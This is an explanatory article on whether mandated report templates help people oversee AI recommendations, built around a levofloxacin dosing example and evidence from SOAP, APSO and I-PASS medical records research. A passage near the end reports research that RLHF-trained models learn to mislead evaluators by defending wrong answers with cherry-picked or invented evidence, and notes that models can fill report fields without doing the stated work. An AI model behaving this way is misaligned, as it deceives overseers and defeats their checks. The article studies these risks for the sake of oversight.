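# Do mandated report structures improve human oversight of AI recommendations?

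## What a mandated report structure is and how it could help or harm oversight

A mandated report structure is a rule that every report of a given kind must contain the same items in the same order. Hospitals have had such rules for decades for admission notes, test results and patient handovers between shifts. A newer proposal would apply the idea to AI systems whose recommendations need a person's approval before they take effect. The system would have to present each recommendation in a set form. This could help the person catch more of the system's mistakes, but a tidy form could also make flawed recommendations look sound.

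Suppose a hospital has an AI system that recommends changes to drug doses. A 70-year-old man with pneumonia is taking levofloxacin, an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys, so that a patient with weak kidneys needs less of it. As free text, the recommendation might read:

> Kidney function has declined, with creatinine at 1.2 mg/dL and estimated clearance around 45 mL/min. I suggest reducing levofloxacin from 750 mg every 24 hours to 750 mg every 48 hours. The patient is otherwise responding well to treatment.

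In a form with six fields, the same recommendation might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Levofloxacin 750 mg every 48 hours instead of every 24 |
| Reason | Estimated clearance 45 mL/min; the lower dose applies below 50 |
| Data used, with dates | Creatinine 1.2 mg/dL (today); age 70; weight 56 kg (two years ago) |
| Alternatives considered | Keep the present dose; change the antibiotic |
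| Confidence | High |
| What would change the recommendation | Clearance of 50 mL/min or more |

Both versions make the mistake of estimating kidney clearance from a body weight recorded two years ago. If the man now weighs 68 kg, his clearance is about 55, and halving his antibiotic dose would undertreat his pneumonia. A doctor with only the free text would have to open the chart to see the problem. A doctor with the form can see it on the third line, but only by reading that far, noticing the date, and not being reassured by the word "high" two lines later.

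### Templates, overseers and errors

A report template is a set of labelled fields, in a fixed order, that the author must fill in. In free text, the author chooses the content and order. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026), a proposal for AI-assisted reports on medical scans, uses templates to specify which findings, measurements and comparisons a report on each type of examination must contain, not only to make reports look uniform. On this view, a single generic template is not enough because a follow-up scan for lung cancer and a prostate scan need different measurements.

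The overseer is the person who must accept, correct or reject the recommendation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to a decision does not in itself improve outcomes.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's work as signal detection, like that of a radar operator who must tell aircraft from noise. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations the overseer recognises as wrong. A false alarm is a correct recommendation the overseer rejects or changes, though *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the term for nearly the opposite, accepting wrong advice. Detection starts with noticing the relevant cue, here the date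 beside the weight, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor attention, motivation and training among the obstacles.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both quantities. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and said how much they agreed. The researchers had secretly altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts disagreed with the altered scores 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. The researchers had told them that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores.

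Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, so the figures describe how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, and the size of the effect could differ in a working clinic.

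*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between two forms of automation bias, following wrong advice and failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. A template makes the second error more likely when it lacks a relevant field, because a doctor working through the listed items may not think of the missing one. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI output the harder it is to verify, and explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias.

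### Routes to benefit and feared harms

A template can make a report's author check more. Breathing rate is the vital sign most often missing from hospital records. *A review of the literature on the accuracy, strengths, and limitations* of ways to measure it gives the time that counting takes as one reason. If the template has a required field for breathing rate, a skipped count leaves a visible blank, and the honest way to fill it is to go back to the patient and count.

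A template can also help the reader notice more, even if the author checks nothing extra. In the dosing example, the AI did no additional work on the patient's weight, but the date appeared in the same place as in every other report, where a doctor who reads twenty reports a day learns to look.

Mandated report structures also raise three fears. One is box-filling, which means completing a required field without doing the work it stands for. A doctor can count a patient's breaths against a watch or estimate the rate at a glance, and the number looks the same in the record. *The accuracy and feasibility of respiratory rate measurements* compared the two methods among general practitioners who were seeing acutely ill adults. Doctors who counted recognised 86% of the patients with fast breathing, compared with 43% for doctors who estimated. The groups were small and the margins of error wide,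 but the gap is large enough to take seriously. A rule that requires only a number cannot close it, because doctors can still estimate.

Copy-forward is the reuse of text from an earlier record, including its errors and outdated facts. The stale weight is an example. Electronic records make this easy. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* describes modern American notes as mixtures of checkboxes, templates, imported text, dictation and typing, which are faster to produce but may also introduce errors.

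False assurance is confidence that comes from a report looking complete rather than from enough checking. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured something close to this. They showed people AI answers with explanations of different lengths and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, readers of long explanations were more confident in the correct answer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old.

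Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) showed a similar weakness, rewarding dense answers with many references even when the references were of doubtful quality. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), by contrast, found that the type of explanation had no clear effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Both results may hold, since type is different from length. The result on length is more worrying for templates, because required fields usually make a report longer.

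### Counting escaped errors

An escaped error is a wrong recommendation that passes review. The expected number is

**escaped errors = reports × error rate × (1 − detection rate)**

A mandated template could improve reports and still let more wrong ones through. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports, 5% are wrong and the overseer catches 60% of those, missing 20 of the 50. With a template, the author checks more and the error rate falls to 4%, but the reports look so thorough that the overseer relaxes and catches only 45% of the wrong ones, missing 22 of the 40. At a detection rate of 50%, the overseer would miss 20, the same number as without the template, so a drop of ten percentage points in detection is enough to cancel a one-fifth cut in errors.

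Sixty per cent may be too high a starting detection rate. The experts in *EduPanel* reached 44%. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. At a detection rate of one third, 33 of the 50 wrong reports would go undetected.

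The two rates in the formula are also related. Dong and colleagues found that experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. If a template leads the author to remove large mistakes, the remaining ones are the hardest to see, and the detection rate drops even though the overseer is as careful as before. A falling detection rate is therefore weak evidence of false assurance unless the errors are of the same kind with and without the template.

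The formula leaves out false alarms. An overseer who rejects everything misses no errors but makes the system useless. At the 10% false-alarm rate from *EduPanel*, an overseer would reject 95 of 950 correct reports. In a hospital, some of those reports would concern patients with failing kidneys, who would then stay on too high a dose.

### What studies measure

Few studies of structured records provide numbers for this formula. Such studies most often measure completeness, the share of required items present in a report, whether or not those items are true. *The Analyzation of Change in Documentation* (Wurster, Fütterer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 17 studies of hospitals that moved from paper to electronic records, a change that can introduce mandatory fields. Seven of the studies measured completeness and two measured accuracy. Completeness is easier to measure because a researcher can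 count filled boxes from the records alone. Measuring accuracy requires some independent knowledge of the patient, and measuring detection requires a reviewer and a set of known errors.

Eleven of the 17 studies reported straightforward improvement, but four of the five with the strongest methods found mixed results. In one of these, completeness improved only in items the computer filled in automatically. Where records showed better adherence to guidelines, Wurster and colleagues could not tell whether treatment had changed or only the paperwork.

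Another of the four shows that records can become much more complete with only a small rise in the share of findings recorded accurately. In *Comparison of accuracy of physical examination findings in initial progress notes*, Yadav, Kazanji and colleagues (2017) compared 500 notes from before and after a hospital's switch to electronic records. They chose patients whose diagnoses determine what an examination must find, so they knew the right entry without having seen the examination. Omitted findings fell from 41.2% to 17.6%, while inaccurate ones rose from 4.4% to 24.4%. If every finding was either accurate, inaccurate or absent, the share recorded rose from about 59% to 82%, but the share recorded accurately rose only from 54% to 58%. Among recorded findings, the share that was wrong rose from about 7% to 30%. Yadav and colleagues advised hospitals to discourage copied notes.

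This was a before-and-after study, which compares records from before a change with records from after it. Hospitals can run such studies on files they already have, but the results mix the effects of the change with those of anything else that changed in the meantime. Here, the later notes came from doctors still new to the system. A randomised trial deals with this by randomly assigning who uses the new format, so the groups should differ in little else. Wurster and colleagues found one randomised trial among their 17 studies.

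Researchers can measure a detection rate directly by planting errors in the material and counting how many the reviewers find. Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues (2014), in *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues*, built two fictitious intensive-care records with 14 safety problems each and gave trainee doctors ten minutes with one of them. The trainees found about 39% of the problems. Only 21% of first-time participants noticed that an antibiotic dose was wrong for the patient's kidneys. Twenty-five trainees took the test again with the other record, after a debriefing and a gap of at least a week. On this second attempt, 48% noticed the wrong dose, and the share of all problems they found rose from about 40% to 63%. No template changed between the two attempts, so training alone can raise the detection rate substantially.

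*Electronic charts do not facilitate the recognition of patient hazards* randomly assigned fifth-year medical students to read a case with 12 planted hazards on screen or on paper. In a diabetes case, the median student found four hazards in the electronic chart and five in the paper chart.

### Why the evidence comes from medicine, and where it may not carry over

Researchers have studied medical records closely because much depends on them. In the United States, the records determine what a clinic can bill, may serve as evidence in court, and are used by reviewers to judge the quality of care. A medical report also has a trained reader who must act on it. Researchers have only begun to run comparable tests on AI agents that report on their own work.

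The analogy may fail because a language model can fill in a field much more easily than a nurse can. A nurse must spend time at the bedside to record an honest breathing rate, so an empty box is informative, and a rule against empty boxes can change what the nurse does. A language model can produce a fluent entry under "alternatives considered" with very little computation, whether or not it compared any alternatives. Every report is then complete, so the overseer learns nothing from its completeness.

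A mandated report structure may also fail as models are trained. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this training optimises AI-written research to appear correct to human judges, and that the remaining errors may not resemble the human errors that reviewers know how to spot.

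Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects reviewers, using a model that is small by present standards. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was right. They accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it, although the model had become hardly any more accurate. In the formula, this means detection fell from 59% to 35%. With 50 wrong reports in a thousand, the number of wrong reports that go undetected would rise from about 20 to about 33. The trained model defended its wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. In a template, that evidence would fill the field an overseer relies on to check the rest.

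## The problem-oriented note and the order in which doctors read

Doctors who look after a patient over days or years write progress notes, short entries on how the patient is doing and what should happen next. The usual structure of these notes comes from Lawrence Weed, an American doctor and biochemist. Weed (1968), in *Medical Records that Guide and Teach (Part I)*, called for a more organised medical record. At the time, hospitals filed information by source, with nurses' notes in one place, laboratory results in another and X-ray reports in a third. Weed wanted doctors to number each patient's problems and tie every test, drug and observation to one of them.

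Weed wanted this partly so that other people could check a doctor's reasoning. HIStalk's *Larry Weed Internal Medicine Grand Rounds Transcript* (2022) reproduces a 1971 lecture in which he leafed through a chart from the host hospital's clinic. The doctors had listed a stroke and severe anxiety, but the chart also included X-rays of a hip and a shoulder, a urinary infection, lung disease and many blood tests that neither listed condition would call for. Weed could not judge the care because he could not tell which problem each order addressed. He told his audience that in medicine "the very structure of the data determines the quality of the output".

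*An Integrated Medical Record and Data System for Primary Care* (Froom, 1977) describes a system in which doctors collect a defined set of information from every patient, draw up a numbered problem list, write a plan for each problem, and then write progress notes under the same numbers. The list excludes suspected diagnoses, so a patient's stomach pain is listed as "abdominal pain" until an examination shows an ulcer. In a case from Weed's lecture, a trainee had entered "rule out diabetes" as a problem. After a normal glucose test, the matter would have looked closed, although the patient still had whatever symptom had prompted the test. Weed's rule restricts what the note's writer may claim, which a field label alone does not do.

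Weed also reported that asking fixed questions uncovered more problems. Staff who were not doctors spent nine to eleven minutes giving each patient a 32-item questionnaire and taking vital signs. They found an average of 5.2 problems per patient that the doctors had been missing. Weed did not explain how his team counted a missed problem, and the change of staff may have mattered as much as the questions.

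### The SOAP note

Each progress note has four parts in a fixed order, which doctors call SOAP after their initials. Here is a note for the man with pneumonia in the earlier dosing example, under the second problem on his list, reduced kidney function.

| Part | What it holds | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | The patient's own account | Feels better, drinking normally |
| Objective | Examination findings and test results | Creatinine 1.2 mg/dL; weight 56 kg |
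| Assessment | What the doctor makes of it | Clearance about 45 mL/min; levofloxacin dose too high |
| Plan | What happens next | Levofloxacin 750 mg every 48 hours; repeat creatinine tomorrow |

A supervisor who reads from the top learns the creatinine and the weight before the dose change, and can decide what to do before seeing the author's decision. But SOAP specifies only what kind of information goes in each part, not when it was measured, so the weight recorded two years ago looks as current as the creatinine beside it.

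### Fletcher's audit experiment

Medical schools took up Weed's format quickly. Froom cites a 1972 survey in which 82% of them taught it, and the US Veterans Administration made it compulsory in its hospitals. Froom calls this acceptance "extraordinary" because only two studies had compared the new records with the old, and neither had shown them to be better.

One of the two bears directly on oversight. In 1974 R. H. Fletcher published a controlled comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of how quickly and accurately reviewers audited the two kinds of record, and how well they identified errors in care. By Froom's account, Fletcher used comparable records in both formats, derived from real ones, and had reviewers answer ten factual questions about them. The reviewers were no faster and no more accurate with the problem-oriented records. Froom gives neither the number of reviewers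 nor a separate result for errors in care, and he cautions that the records may not have been fully representative.

Fletcher's study compared two formats with similar content, which avoids the main weakness of a before-and-after study, but its ten questions were a narrow test. A reviewer could answer correctly that the man weighs 56 kg without asking when someone last weighed him. The result counts against Weed's claim that records filed by source were "essentially useless" for a rigorous audit. It is weaker evidence on whether a fixed format helps a reviewer catch a wrong decision.

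The other study, which D. M. Switz published in 1976, compared the care of anaemia at one hospital a year before the switch and four months after it, and found no appreciable difference. Defenders of the format objected that the hospital had not fully adopted the system, because it had not yet defined its standard set of patient information. The objection is fair, but partial adoption was common. In a 1973 survey that Froom describes, 15% of hospitals had at least one fully converted department and 26% had partly converted.

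### Order without better reasoning

Two doctors, Stephen Goldfinger and Alvan Feinstein, published critiques in 1973. Among their objections, Froom lists too much attention to style, problems considered apart from the whole patient, repeated entries, and writing that took time away from the patient. Feinstein's *The problems of the "problem-oriented medical record"* (1973) also discussed the role of supervision. Sceptics in Froom's review thought that supervision explained much of the apparent benefit, since the format's enthusiasts also checked the notes more closely.

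Goldfinger said he believed in the format but denied that it improved care by itself. Schwartz and Schreiner, in *Remembering the Classics*, quote his complaint that it put too little emphasis on the accuracy of the data. He also argued that a well-organised record could still leave out ambiguous clues from an interview, or a puzzling finding that the doctor was tempted to forget, so an auditor always had to look beyond it. Schreiner adds an example from his own medical record, where "history of thyroid cancer" was the first entry on the problem list for years. In fact, surgeons had removed a benign nodule, in which the laboratory found by chance tiny cancers that never needed treatment. Many of his later appointments began with a question about his thyroid cancer.

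In his 1971 lecture, two years before these critiques, Weed had answered the general charge that lists and numbers would stifle the art of medicine. He replied that art depends on discipline, and that no violinist protested when a conductor repeated a passage thirty times. Three of Weed's allies, Hurst, Walker and Hall, answered Goldfinger by comparing the record to a car. They wrote that a doctor creates a record to audit care and correct the deficiencies, not "merely to look at or polish".

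On this view, much of the critics' case is right. If the benefit comes from the audit, a hospital that requires the format but assigns nobody to read the notes critically should expect little from it. The complaint about time matters less for AI. Takeda's *What has Changed after Dr. Lawrence Weed's paper in 1968?* recounts that doctors' dislike of structured entry contributed to the failure of Weed's own computer system, PROMIS, which some found too authoritarian. That obstacle disappears when a language model fills in the fields, but Goldfinger's objection about accuracy still applies.

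### What doctors read and skip

Readers do not have to follow the order in which a note is written. Healthcare IT News' *Physicians rethinking the progress note* cites C. T. Lin, a doctor and head of medical informatics in Colorado, who noticed that colleagues with paper charts often flipped straight to the assessment. The APSO note suits this habit by putting the assessment and plan first. In the sample note, the wording would stay the same, but the new levofloxacin dose would move to the top and the creatinine and weight to the bottom.

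In *What Do Physicians Read (and Ignore) in Electronic Progress Notes?*, Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014) tracked the eyes of ten hospital doctors as they read three notes. The doctors spent the most time on the "impression and plan", which corresponds to the assessment and plan, and read it very slowly. They went very quickly through medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results, even where those sections were longer. Afterwards they gave a simulated spoken handover for each patient, and only 9% of the content came from outside the impression and plan.

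An error like the stale weight would therefore lie in a part of the note that doctors barely read. However, the doctors in the study by Brown and colleagues were preparing a handover, which gave them reason to focus on the plan, and had not been asked to look for errors. A doctor asked to approve or reject a dose might read differently. Some of the skipping was probably also a sensible response to clutter, since American payment rules had lengthened notes and software had filled them with imported data.

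### Speed, accuracy and preference

*Challenges and Opportunities to Improve the Clinician Experience Reviewing Electronic Progress Notes* (2019) directly tested how the order of a note affects reading time. Twenty-three trainee doctors each read four patient cases of nine notes. One case was in SOAP order, one was in APSO order, one had the assessment ahead of the objective data, and one had an order that varied from note to note. The trainees read the APSO cases fastest, taking on average one minute less than for SOAP and 1.9 minutes less than for the varied order. A case took about eleven minutes on average, so APSO saved roughly 9% compared with SOAP. The researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

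By the same figures, the trainees took 0.9 minutes longer with the mixed order than with SOAP. Keeping to a familiar order therefore saved nearly as much time as switching to the fastest one, which is an argument for mandating a structure whatever its sequence. The trainees rated SOAP the least demanding to read by a small margin, perhaps from habit. Of the 22 who described how they read a single note, 14 said they began with the subjective part and only six with the assessment and plan. The researchers timed the trainees' spoken summaries but did not score them for accuracy.

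Belden, Koopman and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Electronic Health Record Note Prototype*, did measure accuracy. Sixteen primary care doctors did timed searches of four styles of note. In one task they had 30 seconds to find the diagnoses, drug changes and tests ordered, while a researcher interrupted with a question about another patient. The doctors found about 70% of the requested items in a SOAP note and 79% in an APSO note. The odds of finding an item were 1.66 times as high with APSO (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.63), but the true advantage may be slight. The APSO note also had a second column for the patient's history, which may explain part of the difference.

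Moving the assessment to the top saved little time in this experiment. The doctors took a median of 22.0 seconds to search the physical examination in the APSO note and 23.0 in the SOAP note. Two other designs cut this to about 12 seconds by collapsing the section under a header that listed the abnormal findings.

One of those folded notes contained an unintended mistake, a header that did not match the examination text hidden beneath it. The doctors retrieved 69% of the items in that note correctly, compared with 76% when the researchers left the faulty section out. Belden and colleagues write that readers trusted the display less after discovering the mismatch, but they do not report how many readers discovered it. The accident shows that a compact summary, which can save readers time, can also mislead them if it contains an error.

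Doctors like APSO, but the evidence that it saves time is weaker. Belden and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Lin and others in which doctors preferred APSO for both writing and reading notes and thought it was faster, although timing detected no difference. *Successful Implementation of APSO Notes Across a Major Health System* (2017) found widespread adoption and satisfaction in a large health network. But in a 2018 essay on the medical site KevinMD, one doctor reported being unable to adjust to APSO some months after the switch. This doctor reviews trainees' notes in order to supervise them, which is close to an overseer's job.

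*The evolution of office notes and the electronic medical record* objects that APSO's designers meant it for daily notes on hospital patients, whose main concern seldom changes much overnight. A patient who comes to a clinic may have a new complaint, and opening the note with the doctor's conclusion departs from Weed's practice of starting from the patient's account.

### The risk of anchoring

Putting the conclusion first may anchor readers, making them tend to stay with it despite later evidence against it. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for this effect in emergency department patients with known heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a blood clot in the lungs. Before a doctor saw the patient, staff recorded a brief reason for the visit, which sometimes mentioned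 heart failure. When it did, doctors were about a third less likely to test for a clot. Yet clots were equally common in the two groups over the following 30 days, which suggests that doctors diagnosed some of them late.

The study covered 108,019 patients, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM, but nobody assigned the wording at random. JournalFeed, which summarises research for emergency doctors, notes that the two groups had different histories. For example, 43.6% of one group had earlier admissions for worsening heart failure, against 25.5% of the other. Staff may have had good reasons to mention heart failure for some patients, and those reasons could also have influenced the doctors. The reason for a visit is also only a label, whereas an APSO note gives the evidence below its conclusion.

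*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* argues that a suggested diagnosis may influence readers through confirmation bias, leading them to look for findings that support it. If so, a required field for findings that contradict the recommendation might help more than a change of order. If readers instead anchor on whatever comes first, the evidence should come before the recommendation.

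A record of good advice does not necessarily make doctors more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, trainee doctors saw a suggested diagnosis before reading each written case. Those who had first seen a run of correct suggestions later accepted no more wrong ones than those who had not.

None of these studies planted the same errors in SOAP and APSO notes and compared how many of the errors readers caught, so we don't know how much anchoring within a note affects error detection. The time saved is small compared with the harm a missed error can do. An overseer who saved one minute on each of twenty cases a day would gain twenty minutes, which would improve oversight only if some of that time went into checking the data. Putting the evidence first is also a weak safeguard, because a hurried reader can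 scroll past it. Experiments with AI advice have tried a stronger measure, withholding the recommendation until the doctor has formed a judgement.

The 2019 study of trainees proposed separating the order in which doctors write a note from the order in which software displays it, so that readers need not all see the same order. The nurse who must give the levofloxacin could then see the dose first, while the doctor who must approve it would start with the creatinine and the weight.

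## Handing over patients with a fixed script

At a change of shift, the outgoing doctor passes on the facts about each patient and responsibility for their care. British hospitals call this a handover and American ones a handoff. The outgoing doctor is usually there to answer questions, whereas the reader of a progress note has only the text. Because the incoming doctor is taking over responsibility, they have to accept, question or correct someone else's judgement, as an overseer does with an AI recommendation.

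*Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, cites figures from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Communication failures played some part in 30% of malpractice claims and in more than 1,700 deaths over five years, though communication also fails outside handovers. The Commission requires hospitals to standardise handovers. Since 2010, American trainee doctors have also had to receive formal handover training, according to PSNet's *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014).

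### The five elements of I-PASS

The best-studied script is I-PASS, which researchers led from Boston Children's Hospital developed for trainee doctors. On the evening after the change of antibiotic dose, a doctor might use it to hand over the man with pneumonia like this:

| Element | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Tells the receiver whom to worry about | Stable |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is here, what has happened, the present plan | 70-year-old man, third day of treatment for pneumonia, improving. Clearance about 45 mL/min, so levofloxacin now every 48 hours |
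| Action list | Tasks for the coming shift | Check the creatinine result at 6 a.m. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do then | If clearance is 50 or more, go back to every 24 hours. If the fever returns, repeat the chest X-ray |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor restates the case | "He's stable and improving. You've halved the levofloxacin because of his kidneys. I check the creatinine at six, and if clearance is up to 50 he goes back to a daily dose." |

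The outgoing doctor supplies every part of the script except the synthesis, which the receiver has to produce. In the example, the receiver leaves out the fever. The outgoing doctor notices the omission and can repeat the instruction before leaving, whereas someone who writes a report never learns what the reader missed.

A restatement shows whether the receiver heard the message correctly, but not whether the message was true. She can accurately repeat the clearance of 45 without learning that it depends on a weight from two years ago. To learn that, she would have to ask where the number came from. I-PASS has a natural point for that question but no instruction to ask it.

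### Nine hospitals, before and after

The main evidence for I-PASS is a 2014 study of children's wards in nine American and Canadian teaching hospitals. Each hospital recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then recorded errors for another six months at the same time of year. McCarthy and colleagues report that, across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%. Preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions, a drop of 30%. Handovers took 2.4 minutes per patient before the programme and 2.5 after.

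To find errors, a research nurse at each hospital reviewed the records and orders of every patient on the ward five days a week, along with incident reports and accounts from the ward's nurses. Trainees also answered a survey after their shifts. Two doctors then classified each suspected incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. They agreed on 70% of incidents (kappa 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The research nurses did know which period they were reviewing, so a nurse who expected an improvement could have overlooked more incidents after the change.

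A partial check on this is the rate of non-preventable harm, meaning injuries from treatment in which nobody made an error, such as an allergic reaction in a patient with no known allergy. Better handovers should leave this rate unchanged, but a less thorough search would lower it. It went from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100 admissions, a difference well within chance, which suggests that the nurses searched about equally hard in both periods. The check cannot rule out that other safety work in the hospitals during the same months caused the improvement, because that work would also have reduced preventable harm without affecting non-preventable harm.

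The same check is less reassuring for a later version of I-PASS that included patients' families. McCarthy and colleagues reported that harmful errors in seven hospitals fell from 20.7 to 12.9 per 1,000 patient-days, but non-preventable harm fell proportionally more, from 12.6 to 5.2. Whatever lowered the rate of non-preventable harm, perhaps a change in the patients or in how harm was detected, may also have lowered the rate of harmful errors.

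Results in the 2014 study varied a good deal from one hospital to the next:

| Hospital | Errors per 100 admissions, before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 29.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 25.9 | 15.7 | Yes |
| 3 | 56.3 | 39.8 | Yes |
| 4 | 16.2 | 9.5 | Yes |
| 5 | 22.1 | 26.0 | No |
| 6 | 14.4 | 10.3 | Yes |
| 7 | 19.0 | 20.2 | No |
| 8 | 20.8 | 16.6 | No |
| 9 | 10.8 | 7.9 | Borderline |

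Hospitals 1 and 3 began with by far the highest error rates, and without them the combined drop shrinks from 23% to about 13%. An unusually high rate tends to come down at the next measurement even if nobody changes anything, so some of the improvement at these two hospitals may be chance.

Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, with doctors more often stating how ill the patient was and receivers more often restating the case. Yet the error rate did not clearly fall at three hospitals, and at two of those it rose. More complete handovers evidently did not guarantee safer care.

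Diagnostic errors fell by about a third, from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions. Medication errors, which made up half of all errors at the start, fell only from 12.0 to 11.1, a change that could be due to chance. The wrong levofloxacin dose would be a medication error. Many medication errors have nothing to do with handovers, and even in a good handover the receiver learns the dose but gets no reason to recalculate it.

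### The form and the training around it

The five headings were one part of a much larger programme. Trainees attended a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handovers, practised for an hour in role play and simulations, and could work through a computer module. Senior doctors received their own training, then watched handovers and gave feedback. A campaign with a logo and posters reminded staff of the programme.

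Each hospital introduced all of these elements in the same six months, so the before-and-after difference combines the effects of the form and the training with any extra effect of having both. The drop of 5.7 errors per 100 admissions could come almost entirely from the form, or almost entirely from doctors knowing that a senior colleague was listening. The developers acknowledged that they could not tell which elements mattered most. They had bundled them because earlier safety programmes had succeeded that way. To separate the effects, researchers would need four groups of wards, one with the form alone, one with the training alone, one with both, and one with neither.

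Training could plausibly account for a large share of the effect. In the simulation by Stephenson and colleagues, trainees found many more safety problems after practice and a debriefing alone. The nine hospitals tested the I-PASS headings together with training, so a rule that imposed the headings without the training would be a different intervention.

An earlier study by the same team partly shows what the form itself contributed. MDedge's *Handoff intervention cuts medical errors in hospitalized children* describes how two wards at Boston Children's Hospital replaced individual handovers with team handovers in a quiet room, after a two-hour training session and with occasional supervision by senior doctors. Errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the wards kept their old printed template, and only one ward added a computerised form that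 imported data from the patient's record. On that ward, omissions from the written handover became significantly rarer in 11 of 14 categories, compared with two on the other ward, which had the training but not the new form.

The form, then, seems to have mattered more than the training in making the written sheet complete. But software filled in part of the form, and an imported list of medicines is complete whether or not a doctor has looked at it. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a more encouraging 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues, in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance with the handover format from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

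The season may also explain part of the large drop in errors at Boston. The team counted errors from July to September for the "before" period and from November to January for the "after" period. New trainees start work in American hospitals in the summer, so the doctors in the first period had less experience. The nine-hospital study avoided this problem by comparing the same seasons, and its drop in errors was half as large.

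### Thirty-two hospitals and a weaker measure

In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and OToole (2023) extended the programme beyond children's wards in teaching hospitals. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) reports that 2,735 trainees took part at 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals, with coaching from outside teams. Major harmful events related to handovers fell by 47%, from 1.7 to 0.9 per trainee per year, and minor ones fell from 17.5 to 9.3.

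These numbers come from a survey at the end of each rotation, which 59% of the trainees answered. To report an event, a trainee had to remember it and connect it to a handover. The trainees also knew that their hospital had just worked on improving handovers, which might have made them less inclined to blame one. Forgetting alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because major events are harder to forget and fell by as much as minor ones. Still, the survey is weaker evidence than a nurse's review of every chart.

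Two smaller I-PASS studies show how unstable reported errors can be. Both involved family medicine trainees and used their hospital's own reporting system. In one, by McCarthy and colleagues, errors fell from 6.0 to 2.2 per 100 admissions, while in the other the total number of reports rose from 6 to 10. A programme that teaches doctors to discuss errors openly can increase reporting even as care improves.

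The 32-hospital study gives stronger evidence about the handovers themselves, because trained observers assessed them, although these observers also knew whether the programme had started. The share of spoken handovers in which the receiver gave a synthesis rose from 31% to 83%, and the share with all five elements rose from 20% to 66%. About a third still lacked at least one element after months of coaching.

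### Randomised trials

Two trials tested I-PASS in intensive care with a stepped-wedge design, in which units switch to the new method one after another in random order. In any month some units still use the old method, which helps to separate the effect of I-PASS from other changes over time.

The first trial introduced I-PASS in six children's intensive care units in Argentina through a workshop, simulations, observation and feedback, and a publicity campaign. The researchers reviewed 1,465 patient records and found 60.4 events of preventable harm per 1,000 hospital days both with and without I-PASS. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.74 to 1.34, which includes a reduction of a quarter but just excludes the 30% reduction seen in the nine hospitals. Doctors included more of the required items in about the same time as before, but they did not feel that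 communication had improved.

In the second trial, at eight adult units in the United States, staff did notice a difference. MDedge reports that the odds of a clinician feeling unprepared because of a poor handover fell by about 80%, although the confidence interval was very wide (odds ratio 0.19, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.74). Communication errors fell by 3%, according to Periop Leader. But PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* reports that patients spent no less time in intensive care or on a ventilator, and needed no fewer repeat intubations. The clinicians may really have been better prepared, but they may also have gained some false assurance, like the readers of longer AI explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

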